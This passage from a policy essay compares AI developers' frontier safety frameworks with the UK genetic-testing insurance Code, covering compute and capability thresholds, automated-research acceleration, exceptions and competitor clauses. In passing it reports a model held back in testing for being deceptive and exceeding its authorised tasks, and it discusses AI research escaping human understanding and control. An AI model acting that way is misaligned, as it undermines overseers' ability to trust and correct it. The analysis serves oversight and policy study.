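Like the insurers' limits, AI thresholds are fixed numbers that become outdated, but they can become both too broad and too narrow. As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law covers companies it may not have been meant to cover. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, and some of these will fall below the threshold.

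Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods halve that figure every year. After two years it takes 10²⁶, which no longer exceeds the American threshold. The European threshold, a tenth as high, would cover such a model for about three more years. Capable models have already fallen below both thresholds, though not yet demonstrably dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading American models when it appeared in December 2024. The usual estimate of its training computation multiplies six operations by the model's 37 billion active parameters and its 14.8 trillion units of training text. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

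A training threshold also ignores the computing a model uses when it answers a question, although many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. This is sensible, but legislators would still have to act on the advice. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a better safeguard, if officials learn what a model can do before it spreads. A threshold based on ability would avoid the problem, but ability is much harder to measure than computing.

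A limit can also miss models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer could train its most capable model, never sell it, and use it to write code or design the next model. California's law can cover such a model because it applies from the start of training. According to the California Legislature's digest of the law, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market, so an internal model may fall outside it. A moratorium that covered only releases would have the same weakness. The Seoul promise covers developing a model as well as deploying one, so on paper it avoids this problem.

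Developers outside an agreement are the hardest problem, and open-weight models make it worse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A state law may be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no business in that state, even if thousands of residents have downloaded its model. No AI trade body has as much control over its members as the ABI, which already represents 90% of its market.

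The effect of leaving some developers out of a pause depends on how long it lasts. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, so their developers would not catch up during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. During a two-year pause, they could overtake every company that had agreed to stop.

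## Capability thresholds as the trigger for stopping

A developer that has promised to stop under certain conditions needs a way to tell when those conditions are met. Insurers can more easily tell when the Code applies, because it does so whenever they use health information to assess an application. Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require a judgement about what a model can do.

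### From an ability to a response

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability and judges the results. If a model has it, the company applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security.

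Anthropic's first policy specified the evaluations in advance and included a safety margin, so that a model had to be well short of the threshold to pass. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped the margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could confidently predict what a model six times larger could do.

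The same revision weakened one threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify them, and made it a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not automatically require them. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned more about the danger or because the rule was inconvenient.

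The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This makes risk, rather than capability, the trigger for stopping. A model capable of helping a poisoner might still pose little risk if it reliably refuses to help and nobody can steal it. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold therefore adds safeguards first, and stops only if they aren't good enough. The developer has to judge both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work.

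Anthropic's current policy keeps the thresholds but no longer contains a general promise to halt. The company promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals, although it says it can still pause at any time.

### What three developers have written

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has changed its own four times since February, so the wording of the other two may have changed.

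| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: helps people with basic training make a catastrophic weapon. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons tied to automation |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create a known threat. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
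| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates through the use of AI, or a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |

The three companies broadly agree about the danger of helping amateurs make weapons, but their thresholds for research differ much more. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's critical threshold is a fivefold increase. At that threshold, OpenAI promises a stronger response, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Two developers progressing at the same speed could therefore have different obligations, and the developer whose promise sounds stricter might be much further from having to act on it.

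A model crosses Anthropic's higher biology threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist on a team trying to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, which would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. "Ordinarily" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a new model can cross the threshold even if its predecessors were already helpful.

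Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026, saying the change would better track the danger it was worried about. The February version, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concerned weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current version covers weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, so in that respect, at least, the threshold is easier to reach.

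If a model crosses the capability threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most likely threats. It thinks the whole industry should go further and build defences that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The threshold for automated AI research concerns how fast models improve. Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which would then speed it up again. The other dangerous abilities might soon follow, before anyone had prepared for them.

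A developer crosses this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. The combined effect is the same as using nine times as much computing power with the old methods. At double the rate, the developer would make two such years of progress in one, for a combined gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. This combined measure doubles about every 3.8 months at the normal rate and about every 1.9 months at twice that rate.

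Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough to double the overall rate of progress. If AI tools doubled the pace at which methods improve, the yearly gain in efficiency would rise from 3 times to 9 times. The developer's computing power would still grow only threefold, because data centres take time to build. The total gain would be 3 × 9, or 27 times, which equals a year and a half of normal progress. For better methods alone to bring the total to 81 times, or two years of normal progress, they would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their usual pace.

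### Two rewordings

The first wording of this threshold did not make that distinction clear. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling progress in AI's overall abilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, specified overall progress, which is usually harder to achieve.

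Version 3.4 dealt with a less obvious case, in which the easy improvements run out and a developer's yearly gain would fall from 9 times to 3 times without AI tools. The tools bring it back up to 9 times, so the developer is moving no faster than before. But at 3 times a year, a gain of 9 times (3 × 3) would take two years, so the developer is advancing twice as fast as it could without AI, and AI may be doing much of the work.

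Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. The developer in the example meets only the first condition. Anthropic reasoned that AI's growing contribution might only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that the trend continued unchanged. The company wanted to identify the beginning of runaway improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

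This definition of runaway improvement is defensible, but it leaves out another reason to worry about automated research. In documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its own processes might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". That could happen even at a steady ninefold gain a year, if AI systems did most of the research and people only approved it.

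Anthropic previously had a threshold that would have given an earlier warning: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0, published two weeks later, had no such threshold. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but does not add any.

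### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

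The two statements are compatible because the policy counts doublings the company expects as well as those it observes. Counting expected doublings makes sense because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time its test scores show that progress has sped up. On 2 November Anthropic had added to its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

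The evidence put current models very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's own example, that is a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared with the 81 needed, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

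METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found much greater uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, that range implies annual gains of about 17-fold to 729-fold. METR also thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

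Experts who agreed on most of the facts still disagreed about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings and the policy's wording that the company had crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

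Outsiders have no good way to settle the matter, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it points to a problem with thresholds of this kind, since the best evidence that AI research is speeding up will often help developers speed it up further.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and comprehensive logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage or theft by people or other AI systems. On 30 November the company delayed training and paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*,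 reports that it wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. A reader of the policy in July could not have predicted either step from the plan.

### Decisions about weapons

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was not certain that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* cites this as an early case of the company applying safeguards before it had determined what a model could do. If a developer waits for proof that its model can help make a weapon, it may not get that proof until someone has used the model to make one.

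Activating safeguards does not guarantee that they work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. As a result, the company raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known weapons, though it still considered the risk low.

Decisions about whether models cross the higher weapons threshold have become increasingly difficult. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and limited direct access to vetted people and organisations. In November 2026 it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed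 the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

Testing is part of the difficulty, because only skilled people can judge whether a model could replace a rare expert over months of work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic depended heavily on tests that people had to run. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026 and involved designing sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information.

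Poor measurement tends to lead companies to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, as gentic.news argues. A company usually needs positive evidence before it declares a model dangerous, and weak tests produce little of it. Intermediate warning levels would reduce this bias, because the company could act on a partial result without deciding that the model had reached the final threshold.

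Anthropic has already acted on partial results. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, its model for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked. This made it less important for public safety whether the model was judged to have reached the higher threshold, but it also blocked legitimate questions from biologists.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

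In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

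The steady index is weaker evidence than it looks, because progress can stay level when AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, as in the case Anthropic considered for version 3.4. The 88% figure is more informative, since it shows that people were still involved in most of the work. But contributing to a code change can mean anything from writing it to correcting one line. The finding also seems to conflict with remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

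In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in testing rather than a capability threshold. The company had planned to release the model the following month. Reuters reported that it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

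OpenAI therefore held back the model because of how it tended to behave, not because it had gained a new dangerous ability. Capability thresholds alone might not have prevented the release. Developers can also address bad behaviour by training the model differently and testing it again, which is harder to do for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

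### Who should decide

The Code sets a more measurable standard for adding a condition to the list that insurers may consider. A genetic test must be measurably valid, and its results must materially affect premiums. For example, if a result raises a customer's chance of dying during a policy from 2% to 6%, the break-even premium triples. Insurers and doctors can check these percentages against the records of people who carried the gene.

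AI developers have no such records for the worst dangers. They can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but they have to infer from the results whether it could help someone cause an epidemic. Even where they can collect figures, as with the pace of research, they cannot compare them with earlier cases of runaway improvement, because there have been none.

The Code also keeps insurers from deciding on their own requests. They can ask for another condition to be added, but the government decides. Under the safety frameworks, a developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic needs only to produce a "strong argument" for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He writes that any company could persuade itself if the stakes were high enough, and that even people who trust Anthropic to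 judge itself may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same.

Anthropic replies that nobody can yet specify the dangerous abilities, or the safeguards they will require, in much detail beforehand. Its experience since 2023 supports this, as several of its fixed tests became outdated and it found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid. By August 2026 its best task-based tests of automated research were no longer useful because the models scored too highly on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A rigid test can also detect a danger too late. If Anthropic's policy had counted only the progress already observed, the company could not have declared the research threshold met when it did.

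The companies have not always judged in their own favour. Anthropic activated ASL-3 while still unsure that it needed to, and OpenAI shelved a finished model. But these decisions hurt the companies much less than a long halt would, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would judge a threshold that could stop its main business for a year.

The difficulty of specifying abilities is a good reason to let the tests change, but a much weaker reason to let each developer decide whether it has passed them, since an outside body could use the same flexible tests and weigh the same uncertain evidence. Anthropic largely accepts this, writing in its policy that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

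## How exceptions are requested and approved

Only the ABI can ask the government to add a condition to the Code's list. It asks on behalf of all its members, so no insurer can get an exception of its own. The UK government and the ABI set out the procedure in the Code:

1. The ABI gives the government as much notice as it can, then applies in writing.
2. It publishes the application on its website within a month.
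3. Within three months of publication, it gathers the views of the government and interested outsiders.
4. Within six months of publication, at least four independent experts report on the application. They might include a patient representative, a geneticist, an epidemiologist and an actuary. Their recommendation does not bind the government.
5. The government gives the ABI a written decision between six and 12 months after publication.
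6. If the government approves the change, it takes effect within three months of the decision.

The procedure takes at most 16 months, with one month to publish the application, 12 to decide and three to put the change into effect. These deadlines address the insurers' old complaint that nobody knew how long a decision would take.

The Code requires the ABI to publish its application for an exception, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the experts' report or a refusal. The ABI also organises the review of its own application, and the Code doesn't specify who chooses the experts.

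### What the ABI has to prove

An application needs evidence on three points:

- **The condition.** People inherit it in a clear and measurable way, and those with the gene variant have a high probability of developing it. This makes serious illness or death materially more likely.
- **The test.** It detects the variant accurately, the variant is closely related to the disease, and the result is useful to doctors and patients.
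- **The market.** There is a material risk of anti-selection, which would have a material effect on individual premiums.

The Code gives no figures for "high" or "material", but few conditions are likely to meet all three requirements. The most predictive variants tend to be rare, and a rare variant has little effect on prices. Suppose one applicant in 20,000 has a variant that raises the chance of dying during the policy from 1% to 50%. Even if that person buys five times as much cover as everyone else, the break-even premium for the whole group rises by only about 1.2%.

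More common variants usually have the opposite problem of predicting disease less well. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Results of the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance call for evidence*, laboratories could test only for highly predictive variants when officials and insurers first drew up the rules. Carriers of many variants that laboratories can now test for may be more likely to stay free of the disease than to develop it. The number of tests has grown greatly, but the number that could qualify for an exception has probably grown much less.

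Better treatment could also weaken the case for an exception. In September 2025 the company uniQure announced that an experimental gene therapy had slowed Huntington's disease by an average of 75% over three years in an early trial. If such a treatment became widely available, a positive test would be more useful to patients and less alarming to insurers. The Code has no procedure for patient groups to request that a condition be removed from the list, so they would have to make their case at one of the reviews held every three years.

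On 19 March 2026 the UK government added a requirement that the review of any application include relevant research and ethical considerations. People at workshops for the latest review had asked for this. The committee that approved the Huntington's test in 2000 had no such duty. The government did not explain in its notice of the change how much weight ethical objections should carry if the actuarial evidence is strong.

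### Why nobody has applied

The high standard of evidence may help to explain why insurers have not applied for an exception in over 20 years, but the better-supported explanation is that they have had little commercial need to. The UK government's 2026 review found insurers "largely content" with the Code and with their protection against customers who know more than they do. Much of the extra genetic information they receive is diagnostic, which they can already use. Applicants disclosed 1,474 diagnostic results in 2010 and 5,013 in 2024, while predictive results rose only from 1,410 to 2,700. A new exception would also be worth little to insurers, since it would apply only to the minority of policies above the financial limits.

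Insurers would probably have applied for an exception by now if they had found much anti-selection, because they study their claims closely and have warned about it since the 1990s. However, they could be content because they have not yet seen the cost. Some policies last for 50 years, and a customer who discloses everything the Code requires may not claim for decades.

Fear of the public reaction is harder to measure. The ABI would have to publish its application within a month, and any anger would fall on the whole industry. An application could also endanger the agreement itself, because the Code lists disagreement over an application among the events that could make it impossible for the government and the ABI to keep jointly supporting the Code. An insurer with a modest interest in using one more test might reasonably decide not to pursue it.

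The most convincing of these explanations is that insurers have had little commercial need to apply, though the high standard of evidence and the prospect of bad publicity also mean they would need a stronger reason to do so. The lack of applications is therefore weak evidence of how well the procedure works. Nobody knows whether the government could refuse a strong application without losing the industry's support, or approve one without deterring patients from testing.

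### The Cambridge framework

In 2021 the ABI commissioned research on how genetic testing was affecting the insurance market. According to the UK government, the Cambridge Centre for Health Services Research, RAND Europe and Cambridge University took part. The researchers produced a framework of questions to help insurers judge how much a predictive test might affect them. Some questions are about the test, including how many people with a variant develop the disease and whether they can reduce the risk. Others are about behaviour, such as what leads people to take the test.

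The framework would help the ABI decide whether to apply and how to present its evidence. The government would still judge the application against the criteria in the Code.

In 2023 the government asked for views on the framework and received 57 responses, mostly from professionals and organisations. The Department of Health and Social Care warned that so few responses could not represent the wider population.

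| Question | Yes | No | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the framework's questions sufficient? | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Would it improve decisions? | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Could it have unintended consequences? | 63% | 7% | 30% |

A respondent could consistently answer yes to the last two questions, because a standard method makes it easier to see why insurers want a particular test but may also make applying easier. Some respondents feared a longer list of conditions, more people avoiding tests, and higher costs for the health service from treating diseases that a test could have caught early. The government replied, correctly, that any application would face the same independent review as before, but this doesn't address the worry that there would be more applications.

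Some respondents also wanted to remove the question "How many people take the test?" They argued that the answer depends on cost, access and fear as well as on the disease. Insurers have a good reason to ask it, because customers cannot act on a result they don't have. But once the government grants the exception, some people may avoid the test because they would have to disclose the result. Fewer people would then know their risk, and the evidence for the exception would be out of date.

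Another question was whether people would have to disclose old results if the government added a condition. Existing customers are fairly safe, because insurers handle a claim under the rules that applied when the customer took out the policy. New applicants have less protection, since someone could take a test today, when no insurer may ask about it, and have to disclose the result when applying for a large policy in ten years. The Code contains no exemption for tests taken before a change to the list. Adding one would remove a reason to avoid testing now, but would make a new exception less valuable to insurers.

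The government decided to give the framework a limited role. The ABI's consumer guide will explain that insurers consider the framework before applying for an exception, and will describe its criteria in plain language.

### Exceptions that need no approval

Some exceptions are permanent parts of the Code and require no application. Applicants never have to disclose a result obtained exclusively through scientific research, whatever the disease or the amount of cover. For example, someone who learned of a Huntington's result in a study can apply for £1 million of life insurance without disclosing it.

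The word "exclusively" leaves out tests that are prompted by a study but done outside it. For example, if a study finds a variant in one participant and doctors then offer a test to the participant's sister, who is not in the study, her result does not count as a research result. She may have to disclose it if it is for Huntington's and she wants a large life insurance policy.

The exception for favourable results lets insurers offer a lower price to a customer who volunteers one. Unless the Huntington's exception applies, insurers must ignore an unfavourable result, even if the customer disclosed it by accident.

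Disclosing a good test result can only help the person who discloses it, but it could make insurance more expensive for others. Take 100 applicants who each have a parent with Huntington's disease. About 50 of them will have inherited the gene. If 20 take a test and the ten with good results tell their insurers, 50 of the remaining 90 have the gene. The average risk in that group has risen from 50% to about 56%, and an insurer could use this to justify charging all 90 more on the basis of family history, including the 80 who chose not to take a test.

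Nobody can tell how often this exception affects prices, because the Association of British Insurers' figures do not separate the predictive results that helped customers from those that insurers ignored. An application to add a condition would at least leave a public record. Permanent exceptions are quicker and more predictable than applications, but their use has to be counted regularly for anyone to notice when it grows.

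### Virus research and facial recognition

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for what is often called gain-of-function research, meaning research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted between mammals. It also asked scientists doing such research with existing government funding, or with none, to pause voluntarily.

The policy had both kinds of exception. Scientists could continue to test naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to make those viruses more dangerous. For other work, the head of the funding agency could grant an exception if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The policy did not require an outside panel or a published decision.

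Scientists used this exception far more than insurers have used theirs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some researchers had argued that they needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new review process for such research.

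The difference probably has more to do with how much each limit disrupted work than with its wording. An insurer can keep working under a moratorium, but a scientist whose project loses its funding may have to stop. AI developers would be closer to the scientists' position during a pause. A moratorium on training or releasing models is therefore likely to draw many requests for exceptions, and it would need a body with enough staff to judge them quickly. That body should also be more independent than the NIH, which was judging projects it had already chosen to fund.

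In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. It continued to let organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing & Exploited Children use the software to find missing children and victims of human trafficking. In 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely.

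Amazon chose the permitted uses itself and announced them with the moratorium, but it did not publish criteria for other organisations to qualify for an exception. It also did not specify in the announcement whether "police" included federal agencies such as the immigration authorities. Any agency the term did not cover would not need an exception.

### Exceptions in Anthropic's policies

Anthropic's safety framework has included exceptions for trusted users, for its own staff and for emergencies. In each case the company makes the decision.

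| Exception | Who decides | Evidence | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted users, 2026 policy | Anthropic | No stated test for individual users | General information about safeguards, but no required list of exemptions |
| Internal use, 2026 policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own risk assessment | A report every three to six months, with redactions |
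| Emergency, 2023 policy | The board, after consulting government authorities | A "compelling case" that the emergency justifies looser rules | The case, as far as possible |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, and also decides how to interpret it.

Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate research. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it might give a small group of vetted users access to dangerous abilities if their beneficial work could not be done without them. Its example was cancer research at organisations with strong security. In October 2024, Anthropic described a non-binding plan to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

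Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a more demanding standard. The company had to establish criteria for trusted users and demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". These could include vetting, secure access, monitoring and record-keeping. The test is sensible because an exception must leave the public as safe as the filter did. A well-known university might fail it if its accounts were easy to steal.

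Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" but does not repeat the test. The company promises to keep its protections at least as strong as before, so it may still apply the same standard, but outsiders have less to hold it to. Anthropic could help by publishing how many users have exemptions, for what kinds of work, and how many requests it has refused, without naming anyone.

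A company can also reduce the need for exceptions by narrowing the rule. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists no longer needed special permission for ordinary questions, so the company could concentrate its vetting on the riskier requests. But a change for all users deserves more scrutiny than an exemption for one laboratory, since vetting cannot catch a mistake in a rule that applies to everyone.

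**Internal use.** A developer's staff often need a model with fewer restrictions, for example to test what it can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy nonetheless required the company to check internal work automatically for misuse once its models reached ASL-3, and to keep records of that work for at least 30 days. For less dangerous models, the company could switch off its filters case by case, but only for extremely low-risk uses that actively involved its own staff.

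The 2026 policy relies more on reporting. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular reports must also cover any such model, including at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The public may therefore learn about an internal deployment only after it has begun.

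An exception can also arise without anyone approving it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers involved 133 million exchanges with contractors, or roughly 400,000 a day. The company did not know it was making an exception, so preventing it would have required routine checks that the filters were running wherever the company believed they were, not just careful criteria for granting exemptions.

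The disclosure counts in favour of the 2026 policy, which requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. An outsider could not have discovered this departure. But Anthropic disclosed the gap only after it had lasted most of a year, which is a long time for a gap in a safeguard meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered models that needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler temporary measures, such as blocking answers on a subject or switching to a less capable model for it. These had to provide the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. If no such measure was adequate, the company had to withdraw the model from use or, where the weakness was in security, delete its weights. The board and the Trust would see the plan, but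 it did not need their approval.

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The clause appeared among the rules for changing the policy, under which changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust.

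This exception was narrower than its critics might assume, since an ordinary commercial rival would not have met the description. Its weakness was that Anthropic only had to consult the government, so it could have gone ahead even if officials thought the danger was exaggerated. The exception also set no time limit on the looser rules, so they could have outlasted the emergency. A better clause would require a named public body to agree, and would end the exception after a few weeks unless that body renewed it.

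## Clauses that release a developer when its rivals do not stop

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause for a year to work on safety. Each scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 10, counting both its own profits and the danger to everyone. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

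Both companies like the joint pause best. Racing alone is worth only 6, because the company wins the market but might cause a catastrophe. Pausing alone is worth nothing, because the company loses its customers while its rival's model remains as dangerous as before.

If developer A promises to pause whatever happens, and developer B believes it, B pauses too, because it values pausing at 8 and racing at 6. The promise works only because B worries enough about the danger. If B valued racing alone at 10, it would race, and A would keep its promise and get 0.

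A protects itself better by promising to pause only if B pauses too. B can then no longer race alone, so it has to choose between a joint pause, worth 8 to it, and a race between the two, worth 4. It chooses to pause, even if racing alone would have been worth 10. This works only if A can tell what B is doing.

A third possibility is for A to pause at once but keep an escape clause that lets it start again if it finds B racing. If A always knows what B is doing, the result is nearly the same as under the conditional promise, except that A loses some ground before it reacts. If A doesn't know, the conditional promise lets it carry on until it has evidence that B has stopped, while the escape clause keeps it paused until it has evidence that B is still racing.

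### What doubt does to the result

If neither company has promised anything and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pause, pausing is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to A, and racing is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. A therefore races, even though it would prefer a joint pause. If A puts the chance at 80%, pausing is worth 6.4 and racing 5.6, so A pauses. The two options are worth the same when the chance is two-thirds.

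B does the same sum and knows that A is doing it. Two companies that both want to pause can end up racing because each is only fairly sure that the other will pause. If racing alone is worth 10, confidence doesn't help, since a company that is certain its rival will pause still does better by racing. Getting both to pause then requires promises that the companies can check and will act on.

Doubt can also end a pause that has already begun. Suppose both companies have escape clauses and review each other every three months, and each has a 10% chance per review of mistaking an honest rival for a cheat. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, in one review. Over four reviews it falls to about 43%, so the pause would more likely than not collapse within a year even if neither company cheated.

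### The clauses in force

Competitor clauses make a developer's commitment depend on what its rivals do. They usually rest on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose.

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | What a rival must do | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
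|---|---|---|---|
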